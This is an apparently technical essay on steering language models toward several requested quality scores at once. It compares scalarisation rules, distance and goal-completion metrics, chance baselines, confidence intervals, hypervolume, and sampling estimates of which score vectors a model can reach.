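The formula for combining objectives determines which outcome is best, but whether training reaches that outcome also depends on the model. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small models to answer mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They compared nine ways of combining these objectives, including weighted sums and smoothed Chebyshev scalarisation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn, and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum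 did this.

### When no response meets the goal

When the reference point is the user's goal, G, and overshooting counts as well as undershooting, the largest shortfall becomes the max error. Max error is one of several ways to measure how far a response is from G, and these measures can disagree completely.

The goal (4, 0, 4) is a request for well-organised expertise in almost no words. Suppose the model can produce only three responses, with scores of (2, 2, 2), (1, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 4). The best value in each column is in bold.

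| Response | Gaps from the goal | Max error | L2 distance | L1 distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 2, 2, 2 | **2** | √12 ≈ 3.46 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 3, 1, 1 | 3 | **√11 ≈ 3.32** | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 4) | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** | **2** |

Minimizing the max error spreads the error evenly across objectives and selects a response that is middling on all of them. L1 distance counts each point of error equally, whichever objective it falls on, so it selects a response with no expertise but perfect scores on the other two objectives. L2 distance squares the gaps before adding them, so one gap of 4 counts as much as four gaps of 2. This favors the response in between.

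The scorers and responses are the same in every column, and none of the three responses dominates another on gaps, so choosing a distance means choosing a compromise. A specialist who asked for a dense technical note would have little use for the simple sentence at (0, 0, 4), though someone who needed a text message might find it the only usable option.

### Weights and priorities inside the distance

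Users can influence the compromise by weighting each gap. Suppose the specialist gives complexity a weight of k and leaves the other two at 1. Under L1 distance, the weighted totals are 2k + 4 for (2, 2, 2), 3k + 2 for (1, 1, 3) and 4k for (0, 0, 4). All three tie at k = 2, where the choice switches from (0, 0, 4) to (2, 2, 2) as k increases.

No weights make (1, 1, 3) the sole winner under L1 distance. Weighted L1 distance is a weighted sum of gaps, and this response's gaps are exactly halfway between those of the other two, so its total is always the average of theirs. A weighted sum of scores has the same limitation. Under max error, (1, 1, 3) can win. With a complexity weight of 0.5, its largest weighted gap is 1.5, while the largest for each of the other two responses is 2.

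Overshoot and undershoot can also be penalised at different rates, as in goal programming, a planning technique from the 1950s that measures deviations above and below each target separately. For the newcomer who asked for complexity 1, each point of overshoot might add 3 to the penalty and each point of undershoot 1, because an answer that is too simple is still readable.

A strict order of priority, also called a lexicographic order, uses no exchange rates. The procedure keeps the responses with the smallest gap on the most important objective, uses the next objective to choose among those that remain, and so on. It chooses (2, 2, 2) if complexity comes first and (0, 0, 4) if verbosity or coherence does. Such an order is easy for a user to state, but its effects are extreme because the smallest gain on the top objective outweighs any loss on the others. Lower priorities affect the choice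 only when responses tie on the top objective, which will often happen on a five-level scale but rarely on a fine scale such as a word count. Treating nearly equal values as ties lets the lower priorities affect more choices.

### Whether one number can express the goal

All of these rules turn several scores into a ranking, most by computing a single number. Researchers disagree about how much that loses. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximising a reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They note in passing that a scalar (single-number) reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

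Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that no linear weighting favours solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue that an agent that has recorded each component of the reward can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that has observed only the combined reward lacks the information to do so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, later supported the scepticism about scalar rewards. They found that a scalar reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express a multi-objective task in most cases, and identified when it can.

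For steering a single response, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Silver and colleagues also list risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar can represent, so their claim is not limited to weighted sums. The largest shortfall is a single number, and it selects (1, 1). Even a strict priority order fits into one number when each scale has five levels:

25 × (gap on the top priority) + 5 × (gap on the next) + (gap on the last)

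The two lower priorities together can contribute at most 24, which is less than one point on the top priority contributes. The impossibility that Vamplew and colleagues cite applies to continuous scores.

Goals about averages are a harder case. If a user prefers alternating between two kinds of response to either kind alone, no score given to individual responses can express that preference, because the average score of a mixture is never higher than that of the better kind alone.

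In either case, the user's priorities may change, which is a good reason to store every candidate's full score vector and combine the scores only at the end. If the user later decides that brevity matters more than expertise, the system can rerank the existing candidates without scoring them again.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, also try to avoid combining scores early, because they worry that a combined score hides conflicts. They model each objective as a separate party that offers the language model incentives as it generates text. However, they prove that the outcome maximises the user's weighted score minus penalties for departing from the original model, so the user still has to supply the weights.

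### The case for good enough

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's 1956 work on human decisions. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies it to language models by maximising one primary objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above thresholds.

The researchers argue that beyond some point, a higher score on a secondary objective no longer benefits the user. To test this, they generated responses to prompts from a safety dataset and scored them with a reward model for harmlessness, which gave scores from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged each response, and it rated over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher as harmless. Pushing a response from −12 toward 0 therefore adds little safety and may make it less helpful.

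The researchers built this into a method called SITAlign, which adjusts token choices during generation, and compared it with a method that maximises a weighted combination. Their threshold required responses to match or beat a baseline model's on harmlessness half the time. SITAlign met the threshold, and its rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the weighted method's, but the weighted method did better on harmlessness. SITAlign is therefore better only if the threshold marks the point where more harmlessness stops being useful. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness rose a little and then levelled off while helpfulness fell, which fits their argument.

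One objection is that a safe threshold depends on the application. If up to 10% of the responses scoring above −12 are harmful, a threshold of −12 may be adequate for a joke generator but far too low for medical advice. The researchers reply that choosing a threshold is not particularly difficult, since a strong judge model or human feedback can help find it. That works when the acceptable failure rate is clear, but a judge model can't determine what that rate should be.

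Agnihotri and colleagues are less confident that anyone knows the thresholds in advance. Their method, Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), trains a model on pairwise comparisons and solves

maximise P(win on the primary objective) − τ × (divergence from a reference model)

subject to P(win on objective k) ≥ bₖ for every secondary objective k

where τ sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. The probabilities are averages over prompts and over responses from the source of the training data. A threshold of 0.6 on harmlessness means that the model's responses should win at least 60% of comparisons on harmlessness.

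During training, each secondary objective has a multiplier that rises while the objective is below its threshold and falls, but never below zero, while it is above. The multipliers act as weights, so the user chooses an acceptable level for each objective and the algorithm finds the weights. Because estimates from limited data contain errors, MOPO applies each threshold to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the objective. It also updates the thresholds during training, setting each to a fraction of the level the model recently achieved.

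In a test with three objectives, MOPO reached average normalised rewards of 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone gave, in the same order, 0.76, −0.42 and −0.23. PARM, which takes weights from the user, reached 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so MOPO did better on helpfulness and humour but worse on harmlessness. MOPO's thresholds take effect during training, so it is unsuitable for requests that vary between users.

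A further weakness of thresholds on expected values, which both SITAlign and MOPO use, is that the average can meet the threshold while most responses fall below it. In the earlier example with responses (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), a user might want to maximise the first score while keeping the second at 1 or higher. If the threshold applies to every response, the best choice is (1, 1), which weights cannot select. If it applies only to the average, the model can get a higher first score by producing (4, 0) three quarters of the time and (0, 4) the rest. The average is then (3, 1), which meets the threshold, but three quarters of the responses score 0 on the second objective. A procedure that selects among finished responses can avoid this by checking each one against the threshold.

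*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing also protects against over-optimisation. Satisficing removes the pressure to raise secondary scores without limit, but the primary objective is still maximised, so flaws in its scorer matter as much as before.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

Satisficing requires a primary objective and a threshold for each of the others. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, argue for a rule that needs neither. They point out that the right weights are often unknown in practice, and that methods for inferring them rely on information about the user that may be missing or misleading. Their method, RMOD, plans for the least favourable weights:

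maximise the minimum over w of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The least favourable choice puts all the weight on the lowest score, so the rule maximises the score of the worst-served objective. RMOD applies it to predicted scores while the model writes, together with a penalty for straying from the original model.

The RMOD paper's main example is safety. A system should never neglect safety, but one that optimizes only for safety may refuse to provide any information. Raising whichever objective scores lowest guards against both failures. In the paper's tests, with up to 10 objectives, RMOD achieved higher worst-case rewards than the methods it was compared with.

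The rule can be wasteful. Given the responses (4, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 2), it selects (2, 2, 2), giving up four points in total to gain one. If an objective is hard to improve for a particular prompt, the rule can direct all the effort to it while the others stagnate. RMOD softens this with a setting that spreads the weights across the objectives at low values and concentrates them on one at high values. When every candidate has the same lowest score, comparing the next-lowest scores breaks the tie.

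A more basic problem is that the scores may not be comparable. Picking out the lowest score is meaningless if one scorer runs from −36 to 0 and another from 0 to 4. Putting all scores on a 0–4 scale helps, but it assumes that a 1 on coherence is as bad as a 1 on humour, which few users would accept. For a goal vector, the rule should use the gaps between requested and actual scores instead of the raw scores. Otherwise it would favour raising the complexity of an answer even when the user requested a complexity of 1.

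A request can combine these rules by setting thresholds for failures that nothing can make up for and using a distance for everything else. In the running example, the newcomer could require a coherence of at least 3, then ask for the smallest max error from (1, 3, 4), with L1 distance to break ties. Given candidates at (1, 3, 2), (1, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 4), the threshold removes (1, 3, 2) even though it matches the goal on complexity and verbosity. The max errors of the other two are 2 and 1, so the newcomer gets (2, 3, 4), which is slightly too complex but as coherent and detailed as requested. If no candidate reached a coherence of 3, the request would need a fallback, such as returning the most coherent response with a warning.

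## Scoring goal completion: exact match, largest error and distance

The distances used to rank candidate responses to one request can also measure how well a steering method works over hundreds of requests. The evaluator compares the response's scores with the requested scores in each trial, then averages the results over all trials. These averages need a baseline, because a model that ignores the request still matches some goals by chance and comes close to many others.

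### Four measures of one response

Let dᵢ = |rᵢ − Gᵢ| be the gap between the received and requested scores on objective i. Suppose the newcomer who asked for (1, 3, 4) gets a response scored (3, 2, 4). It is two levels too high on complexity, one level too low on verbosity and correct on coherence, so the gaps are 2, 1 and 0.

| Measure | Formula | Result for (3, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 1 if every gap is 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |
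| Max error | the largest of d₁, …, dₙ | 2 |
| L1 distance | d₁ + … + dₙ | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| L2 distance | √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) | √(4 + 1 + 0) ≈ 2.24 |

Goal completion is the share of responses, over many trials, that match the request on every objective. Higher is better for goal completion, and lower is better for the other three measures.

For any response, max error is at most L2, and L2 is at most L1. With one objective, √(d₁²) is d₁, so all three are equal. This is why each method's max error equals its L2 in Nakamura and colleagues' single-objective results.

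L2 stays the same or grows with each added objective, because the new term under the square root is never negative. If every gap is 1, L2 is 1 for one objective, 1.41 for two and 1.73 for three. Max error also tends to rise, because each added objective is another chance of a large gap, but on a scale from 0 to 4 it never exceeds 4. Dividing L1 by the number of objectives gives the average gap, which is easier to compare between studies. For example, *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requests five scores at once, so an L1 distance of 2.16 in its results is an average gap of 0.43 levels.

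Exact match is the usual rule when attributes are categories. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) counts a text as a success only if classifiers detect both the requested sentiment and the requested topic. On a scale with ordered levels, this rule discards information. Chang and colleagues object that binary accuracy gives the same score to responses that deviate from the request in quite different ways, and use L2 distance instead.

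But you also can't tell from an average distance how often a method meets the goal exactly. Suppose method A misses one objective by one level in every trial, while method B matches the goal in 60% of trials and misses by three levels in the rest. Method A has the lower average max error, 1 against 1.2, although it never meets the goal. A is the better choice for someone who can tolerate a small miss, but not for someone who needs the exact scores.

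### Completion within a tolerance

As in the robotics tasks, an evaluator can accept small gaps. With a tolerance of t, a response succeeds if

|rᵢ − Gᵢ| ≤ t for every objective i

which is the same as saying that its max error is at most t. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit for testing how far people can control generative models, define success on continuous scales this way. Their example is to aim for a score of 0.33 and accept anything within 0.05 of it. They note that the definition extends to several unrelated attributes, such as formality and sentence length. If the units differ, an evaluator can divide each gap by its own tolerance, say 20 words for length and half a grade for reading level, and require the largest ratio to be at most 1.

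When scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, average max error and completion are directly linked. Let C₀ be the exact completion rate and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the rates within one, two and three levels. Then

average max error = 4 − (C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + C₃)

because a response with a max error of 2, for instance, fails at tolerances 0 and 1 and passes at 2 and 3. Method A has rates of 0, 1, 1 and 1, while method B has 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. Publishing C₀ and C₁ beside the average therefore reveals the difference between them.

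The tolerance should also fit the precision of the request. Chang and colleagues gave models rewriting instructions such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". Before measuring the error, they sorted the requested and actual changes into the ranges those words imply, with boundaries at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this sorting, a model could lose points for missing a change of 0.3 when the prompt only said "more formal".

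### What a model earns by ignoring the request

Suppose an evaluator draws each requested score evenly from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, independently of the others, and the model never sees the goal. If its response scores (a, b, c), the chance of an exact match is

P(G₁ = a) × P(G₂ = b) × P(G₃ = c) = 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.8%

The chance is 4% for two objectives and 20% for one. It doesn't depend on the values of a, b and c, so the result holds for every response and any mixture of responses. On the six-level political scale that Nakamura and colleagues also used, the chance is 16.7% for one objective, 2.8% for two and 0.5% for three.

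The simplest baseline confirms the calculation. It sends the user's original prompt to the model and takes one response, so the goal has no influence on the text. On the scale from 0 to 4, it completed 21.67% of goals with one objective, 4.00% with two and 0.33% with three.

A completion rate of 24% on one objective is therefore a weak result. Subtracting chance in the way that Cohen's kappa does gives

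(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.05

or 5% of the possible improvement over chance. The same 24% on three objectives would be 30 times the chance rate.

### Why distances favour the middle

Now suppose a model ignores the request and always produces a response that scores 2 on every objective. The requested score is 2 with probability 1/5, one level away with probability 2/5 and two levels away with probability 2/5. The expected gap is

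0 × 1/5 + 1 × 2/5 + 2 × 2/5 = 1.2

For n objectives, all gaps are 0 with probability 0.2ⁿ and at most 1 with probability 0.6ⁿ, while no gap exceeds 2. The expected max error is therefore

4 − (0.2ⁿ + 0.6ⁿ + 1 + 1) = 2 − 0.2ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ

which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 1.78 for one, two and three objectives. The expected L1 distance is 1.2n. L2 has no equally short formula, but averaging over all 5, 25 or 125 possible goals gives 1.2, 1.87 and 2.36.

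The table compares this response with two others that also ignore the request. Each cell lists the values for one, two and three objectives.

| Scores received | Exact match | Within one level | Max error | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 20%, 4%, 0.8% | 60%, 36%, 21.6% | 1.20, 1.60, 1.78 | 1.20, 1.87, 2.36 |
| Random, 0 to 4 | 20%, 4%, 0.8% | 52%, 27%, 14.1% | 1.60, 2.27, 2.63 | 1.60, 2.55, 3.24 |
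| Always 4 | 20%, 4%, 0.8% | 40%, 16%, 6.4% | 2.00, 2.80, 3.20 | 2.00, 3.17, 4.03 |

All three have the same exact-match rate, but their distances differ widely. A steering method could reduce its average distance just by making every response more moderate, regardless of the requested scores. Allowing a tolerance in exact match partly brings back this problem, because a response in the middle of the scale is within one level of more goals than a response at either end.

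The response that always scores 2 is hypothetical and may not be reachable. A coherence of 2 means text that is only partly clear, and current models rarely write such text unless asked. A more realistic default would score 2 for complexity, 2 for verbosity and 4 for coherence, close to the averages in HelpSteer2. It would match the goal exactly 0.8% of the time and come within one, two and three levels 14.4%, 60% and 80% of the time, so its expected max error is 2.45. Its expected L2 distance is 2.98. Nakamura and colleagues' best average max error for three objectives is 2.37, only slightly below this default's and well above the 1.78 of the response that always scores 2.

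The most direct baseline is the unsteered model. An evaluator can score one response to each original prompt and compare it with all 125 goals, so the result doesn't depend on which goals were drawn. A second baseline compares each steered response with a goal from another trial. If the average distance rises sharply, the steering was specific to each goal, but if it barely changes, the method mostly moved responses toward the middle of the score range.

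Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. τ-bench tests whether AI agents handle customer requests correctly, and in some tasks the right action is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In Chang and colleagues' text-rewriting study, a small model returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of prompts, which trivially avoids side effects.

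Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that repeated attempts can look like steering. They showed people a picture made by an image generator and gave them five tries at reproducing it with the same generator. A program then rewrote each person's first prompt the same number of times without any knowledge of the target. These blind rewrites produced more than half as much improvement as the people achieved.

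### How many trials a result needs

A completion rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. If the observed rate is p and the N trials are independent, its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a rate of 24% in 300 trials, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate, from 19.2% to 28.8%. This includes 20%, the rate expected by chance on one objective, so 300 trials are too few to distinguish this result from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

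The "±" in a table of results may instead be the standard deviation across sets of prompts. Nakamura and colleagues ran each configuration on three sets of 100 prompts and report this figure. For one method with a completion rate of 24.00%, it is 4.32 points, about what sampling error alone would produce between sets of 100. It is larger than the standard error of the overall rate because the overall rate combines all three sets.

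Comparing two methods involves the uncertainty of both. If one completes 24% of goals and another 31%, each in its own 300 trials, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. The 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 14 points. Testing both methods on the same prompts and goals is more precise because some requests are hard for every method. Miller's formula for such paired trials is

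SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

where the correlation is between the two methods' results on the same trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the interval narrows to between 2 and 12 points.

The usual interval breaks down when successes are rare, as they are with three objectives. After 0 matches in 300 trials, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as though failure were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 trials, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval:

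(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

For 0 matches in 300, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%. The best three-objective result in Nakamura and colleagues' main test, 2.33%, is 7 matches in 300. The usual 95% interval for that result runs from 0.6% to 4.0% and includes the chance rate of 0.8%, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 4.7% and excludes it. This is some evidence of steering, but it is weaker than it looks because the result comes from the best of seven methods.

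Bowyer and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian interval that is equally easy to compute. It first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures.

All these formulas assume independent trials. The 2,048 trials in Chang and colleagues' main test may not be independent, because they come from 64 source texts with 32 goals each, and a text that is hard to rewrite for one goal may be hard for the others. If the correlation between trials on the same text were 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 31 × 0.1 = 4.1 times as large and the standard error would about double. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Evaluators should report the number of distinct prompts as well as the number of trials. Drawing several responses to each prompt reduces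 the randomness from sampling text, but not the uncertainty from having few prompts.

Running more trials does not reduce uncertainty in the scorer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined evaluations that use a language model as the judge. In its tests on safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. If a reported standard error of 2.5 points were 60% too small, the correct value would be 6.25 points. Repeating part of the evaluation with another judge and a reworded definition gives an estimate of that variation.

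### Choosing which goals to test

The completion rate also depends on which goals the evaluator picks. Chang and colleagues argue for spreading goals evenly over the possible combinations, because collections of real requests contain mostly common combinations. For example, people often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. A model could fail badly on the rare requests with little effect on its average over real requests.

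An even spread, however, gives odd and possibly unreachable requests, such as (4, 0, 4), the same weight as useful ones.

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, selected combinations that were common in their datasets, such as (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used one goal for the whole test. The right baseline for such a goal is the share of unsteered responses that already match it, since (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) was already the most common combination in the unsteered model's responses. The rate of exact matches expected by chance with five objectives and evenly drawn goals, one in 3,125, does not measure how hard this combination is to reach.

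A third option is to sample the goal from the model's own outputs, as Vafa and colleagues did with images. This guarantees that the model can produce the target, though perhaps not from the prompt in the test. It also raises the chance of a match without steering. If p(v) is the share of the model's outputs with score vector v, a fresh response that ignores the goal matches it with probability

Σ p(v)²

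Suppose a model produces three score vectors in 50%, 30% and 20% of its outputs, and the goals follow the same distribution. If the model ignores the goals, its outputs will match them exactly with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. Always producing the most common vector would match half of all goals.

Evenly drawn goals are better than real requests for finding weaknesses, but worse for predicting how satisfied users will be. An evaluator can do both with one dataset by recording results for each goal and then weighting them by how often users request that goal. However, 300 trials spread over 125 goals leave only two or three trials per goal, so it makes more sense to report results by the requested level of each objective, for example by grouping all trials with a verbosity goal of 0.

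### Counting only the prompts that missed

Zhang and colleagues define their success rate as

number of responses that match after steering / number that missed before steering

The Pre-Control paper removes every prompt whose ordinary response already matches the goal and applies its method only to the rest, so its table has no success rate for the unsteered model. Its reported success rates of 6.60% to 30.68% are therefore not comparable with completion rates over all prompts.

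Suppose 20 of 100 ordinary responses match the goal and steering corrects 8 of the other 80. The success rate is 10%. If the system keeps the 20 responses that already matched, completion over all prompts is 28%. In general, with a share b that matched before steering and a success rate s on the rest,

overall completion = b + (1 − b) × s

This describes a system that scores its first response and steers only if that response misses the goal, which is a sensible design. A system that steers every prompt could do worse than no steering. If it spoiled 15 of the 20 original matches and corrected 8 of the 80 misses, overall completion would fall from 20% to 13%, but the success rate would still be 10%.

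A second attempt can also succeed by luck. Suppose half of the prompts have a 40% chance of a matching response on each draw, and the other half have no chance. On the first draw, 20 of 100 responses match. Of the 80 prompts that missed, 30 belong to the easier half, and a second draw with no steering matches the goal on 12 of them. Simply trying again therefore succeeds on 15% of the prompts that missed. When the model samples at random, the baselines should include a plain second draw.

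### Hypervolume measures the options

Many studies of competing objectives report hypervolume, which measures how much of the score space a set of responses covers. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most commonly reported metric in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Hypervolume treats higher scores as better. Each response covers the box between a fixed reference point and its scores, and hypervolume is the total volume of these boxes, counting overlaps once.

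With two objectives, the volume is an area. Suppose three users ask for (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) and each receives exactly that. With a reference point of (0, 0), the area can be divided into vertical strips:

| First score | Height covered | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 11 |

If the first user instead receives (3, 3), the second (1, 4) and the third (4, 1), goal completion drops from 100% to 0% and the average max error rises from 0 to 2.33. Hypervolume is still 11 because it depends only on the set of responses, not on who received them. It measures the available trade-offs, so it cannot show whether users got the scores they requested.

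de las Heras Molins and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained agents to play Tetris, Snake and a battle-arena game with several objectives each. One agent took weights on the objectives as an input, and two others had no such input and so could not respond to a user's preferences. In the battle game, one of the agents without the input had a hypervolume of 1.33, against 0.37 for the agent that could respond. It also led in Snake, by 1.17 to 1.02, and only in Tetris did the responsive agent have the highest value.

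The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Moving that point from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the example cuts the hypervolume from 11 to 4, and only (3, 3) still contributes, although two users asked for the other two responses. Even with the original reference point, removing (3, 3) would reduce the hypervolume by 4 and removing (4, 1) by only 1, so the measure gives more weight to balanced responses than to extreme ones.

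Hypervolume is useful for comparing the options two methods offer when users want as much as possible of each quality. Zhang and colleagues used it this way to map the trade-off between coherence and complexity. It can be misleading when users request particular levels, because adding a response at (4, 4) would raise the area to 16 even though none of the three users wanted it.

*UniARM* (2026) and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) therefore report a second measure, the mean inner product, which multiplies each score by the user's weight for that objective, adds the results and averages over responses. Like any weighted sum, it cannot express a request for a particular score on an objective.

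Rank correlation is easier to adapt. de las Heras Molins and colleagues compute it separately for each objective, to test whether a higher weight leads to a higher score. With a goal vector, the requested level replaces the weight. A value of 1 means that higher requests always received higher scores, and −1 means that they always received lower scores. In the example with three users, the correlation on each objective is 1 before the swap and −0.5 after it. In Snake, the responsive agent had a correlation of 0.96 on one objective and −0.66 on another, so raising the weight on the second objective tended to lower its score.

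*Bone Soups* (2025) uses a stricter test, the share of request pairs whose order the responses preserve on every objective at once. The swap reduces this share from 1 to 1/3. Neither test measures accuracy, because a system that always overshoots by one level can still preserve the order perfectly. Both are most useful when reported with a distance, because a system can lower its distance without responding to the request at all.

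### Which figures to report

An evaluation with goal vectors should include the following:

1. The exact completion rate and the rate within one level, with the number of matches, trials and distinct prompts. The intervals should be Wilson or Bayesian if there are few trials or few matches, and should account for several trials on the same prompt.
2. The average max error and the average gap on each objective. L2 is worth adding if the steering method minimises it or if earlier studies used it.
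3. The same measures for the unsteered model and for shuffled goals, along with the chance rate of exact completion.
4. The rank correlation between requested and received levels on each objective.
5. The way the evaluator chose the goals, with results by requested level. If the study excludes prompts that already matched, it should state how many and give the completion rate over all prompts.
6. The difference between methods on the same prompts and goals, with its standard error.
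7. The main results on a second scorer that played no part in steering.

Hypervolume belongs in this list only when the study also asks what trade-offs are available, and then with its reference point.

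## Testing whether the requested scores can be reached

Nakamura and colleagues had a low completion rate on three objectives, but it is unclear from that result how many misses came from weak steering and how many from impossible goals. A better method could fix weak steering, but if the goal is impossible, the request has to change.

One way to tell which is the cause is to try a stronger method. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked models for reading passages at five levels of difficulty, each defined as a band of US school grades. With a single prompt, gpt-5-mini hit the requested band 31.6% of the time and grok-4.1-fast 21.1%. The researchers then built a loop in which a program calculates a passage's grade and prompts the model to replace words or restructure sentences. The program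 keeps an edit only if the passage lands in the band or moves closer to its centre, and still contains most of the original names, numbers and keywords. Within five rounds, the success rate rose to 92.5% for gpt-5-mini and 98.8% for grok-4.1-fast.

Nearly all the requests in the second test were therefore reachable, which suggests that the method caused most of the earlier misses. The comparison is imperfect because the loop edited existing passages, while the single prompts had to produce new ones. The same formulas guided the loop and determined success, so the result does not show that readers would find the passages easier or harder as intended.

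If the stronger method fails too, the cause is still unclear. *GenCtrl* addresses this with a sampling test that estimates which scores a model can produce.

### Reachable sets, controllable sets and calibration

Cheng and colleagues take their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs drive a system to a desired state. Here the system is the response model, which starts from a context such as the user's prompt. The inputs are whatever the steering method can change, such as added instructions or feedback on an earlier response.

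The reachable set for one starting context contains every score vector v that the model can produce after a given number of turns:

R = {v : some sequence of inputs leads to a response with r = v}

On a continuous scale, v counts as reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to a response whose maximum error from v is at most a tolerance γ.

The controllable set contains the score vectors that the model can reach from every starting context. Failure on a single prompt excludes a vector from this set, so Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which contains the vectors reachable from at least a share 1 − α of contexts. If the model can reach (1, 3, 4) from 92% of users' prompts, that vector belongs to the α-controllable set for α = 0.1 but not to the controllable set.

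Calibration is how closely the scores a response receives match the scores the user requested. Cheng and colleagues measure it with correlations and the average gap between the two. A model can reach every score and still be badly calibrated. In one of their tests, two image generators covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

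### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

Nobody can try every possible input, so the test draws inputs at random and records which scores come up. For one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Fix the response model, the scorers, the number of turns and a source of random steering inputs, such as a large pool of rewritten prompts.
2. Divide the possible scores into N bins. Three objectives with five levels each give 125 bins, one per score vector. A continuous scale from 0 to 1 with γ = 0.1 needs 10 bins.
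3. Choose a probability p below which a bin is too rare to matter, and an acceptable risk δ of overlooking a bin that does matter.
4. Calculate the number of samples, m.
5. Draw m inputs independently, generate a response to each and score it.
6. Put every score vector that occurred into the estimated reachable set. On a continuous scale, include everything within γ of an observed score.

The formula for m is

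m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

If a bin receives at least a share p of all responses, one response misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent responses all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound to δ and solving for m gives the second term of the formula. The first term is needed because fewer than N responses cannot fill N bins.

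For N = 125, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01:

m ≥ log(0.05/125) / log(0.99) = 7.824 / 0.01005 ≈ 778.5

so the test needs 779 responses to one prompt.

With p = 0.01, the test is not guaranteed to find all 125 score vectors, because at most 100 can each have a probability of 1% or more. If the requests are drawn evenly from the 125 goals and the model meets every one perfectly, each vector occurs 0.8% of the time, which is below the threshold. Lowering p to 0.008 raises m to 975. If the model met each request only half the time, p would have to be 0.004 and m would be 1,953.

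Cheng and colleagues checked the bound by repeating the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small model, with formality as the objective. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence. Some excess is expected because the bound makes no assumptions about the distribution of the model's scores.

### What the guarantee covers

A score vector that occurs in the sample is reachable, at least as measured by the scorers, but a missing vector may just be rare. If (4, 0, 4) is missing after 779 responses, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the tested inputs produce it less than 1% of the time. A vector with a probability of 0.1% has a 46% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

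Rare score vectors can still be useful goals. Suppose 1.5% of responses to the question about starting a company score (1, 3, 4). A set of 128 responses will then include at least one with those scores about 86% of the time. A method that draws many responses could therefore meet this goal, and failing to do so would be a fault in the method.

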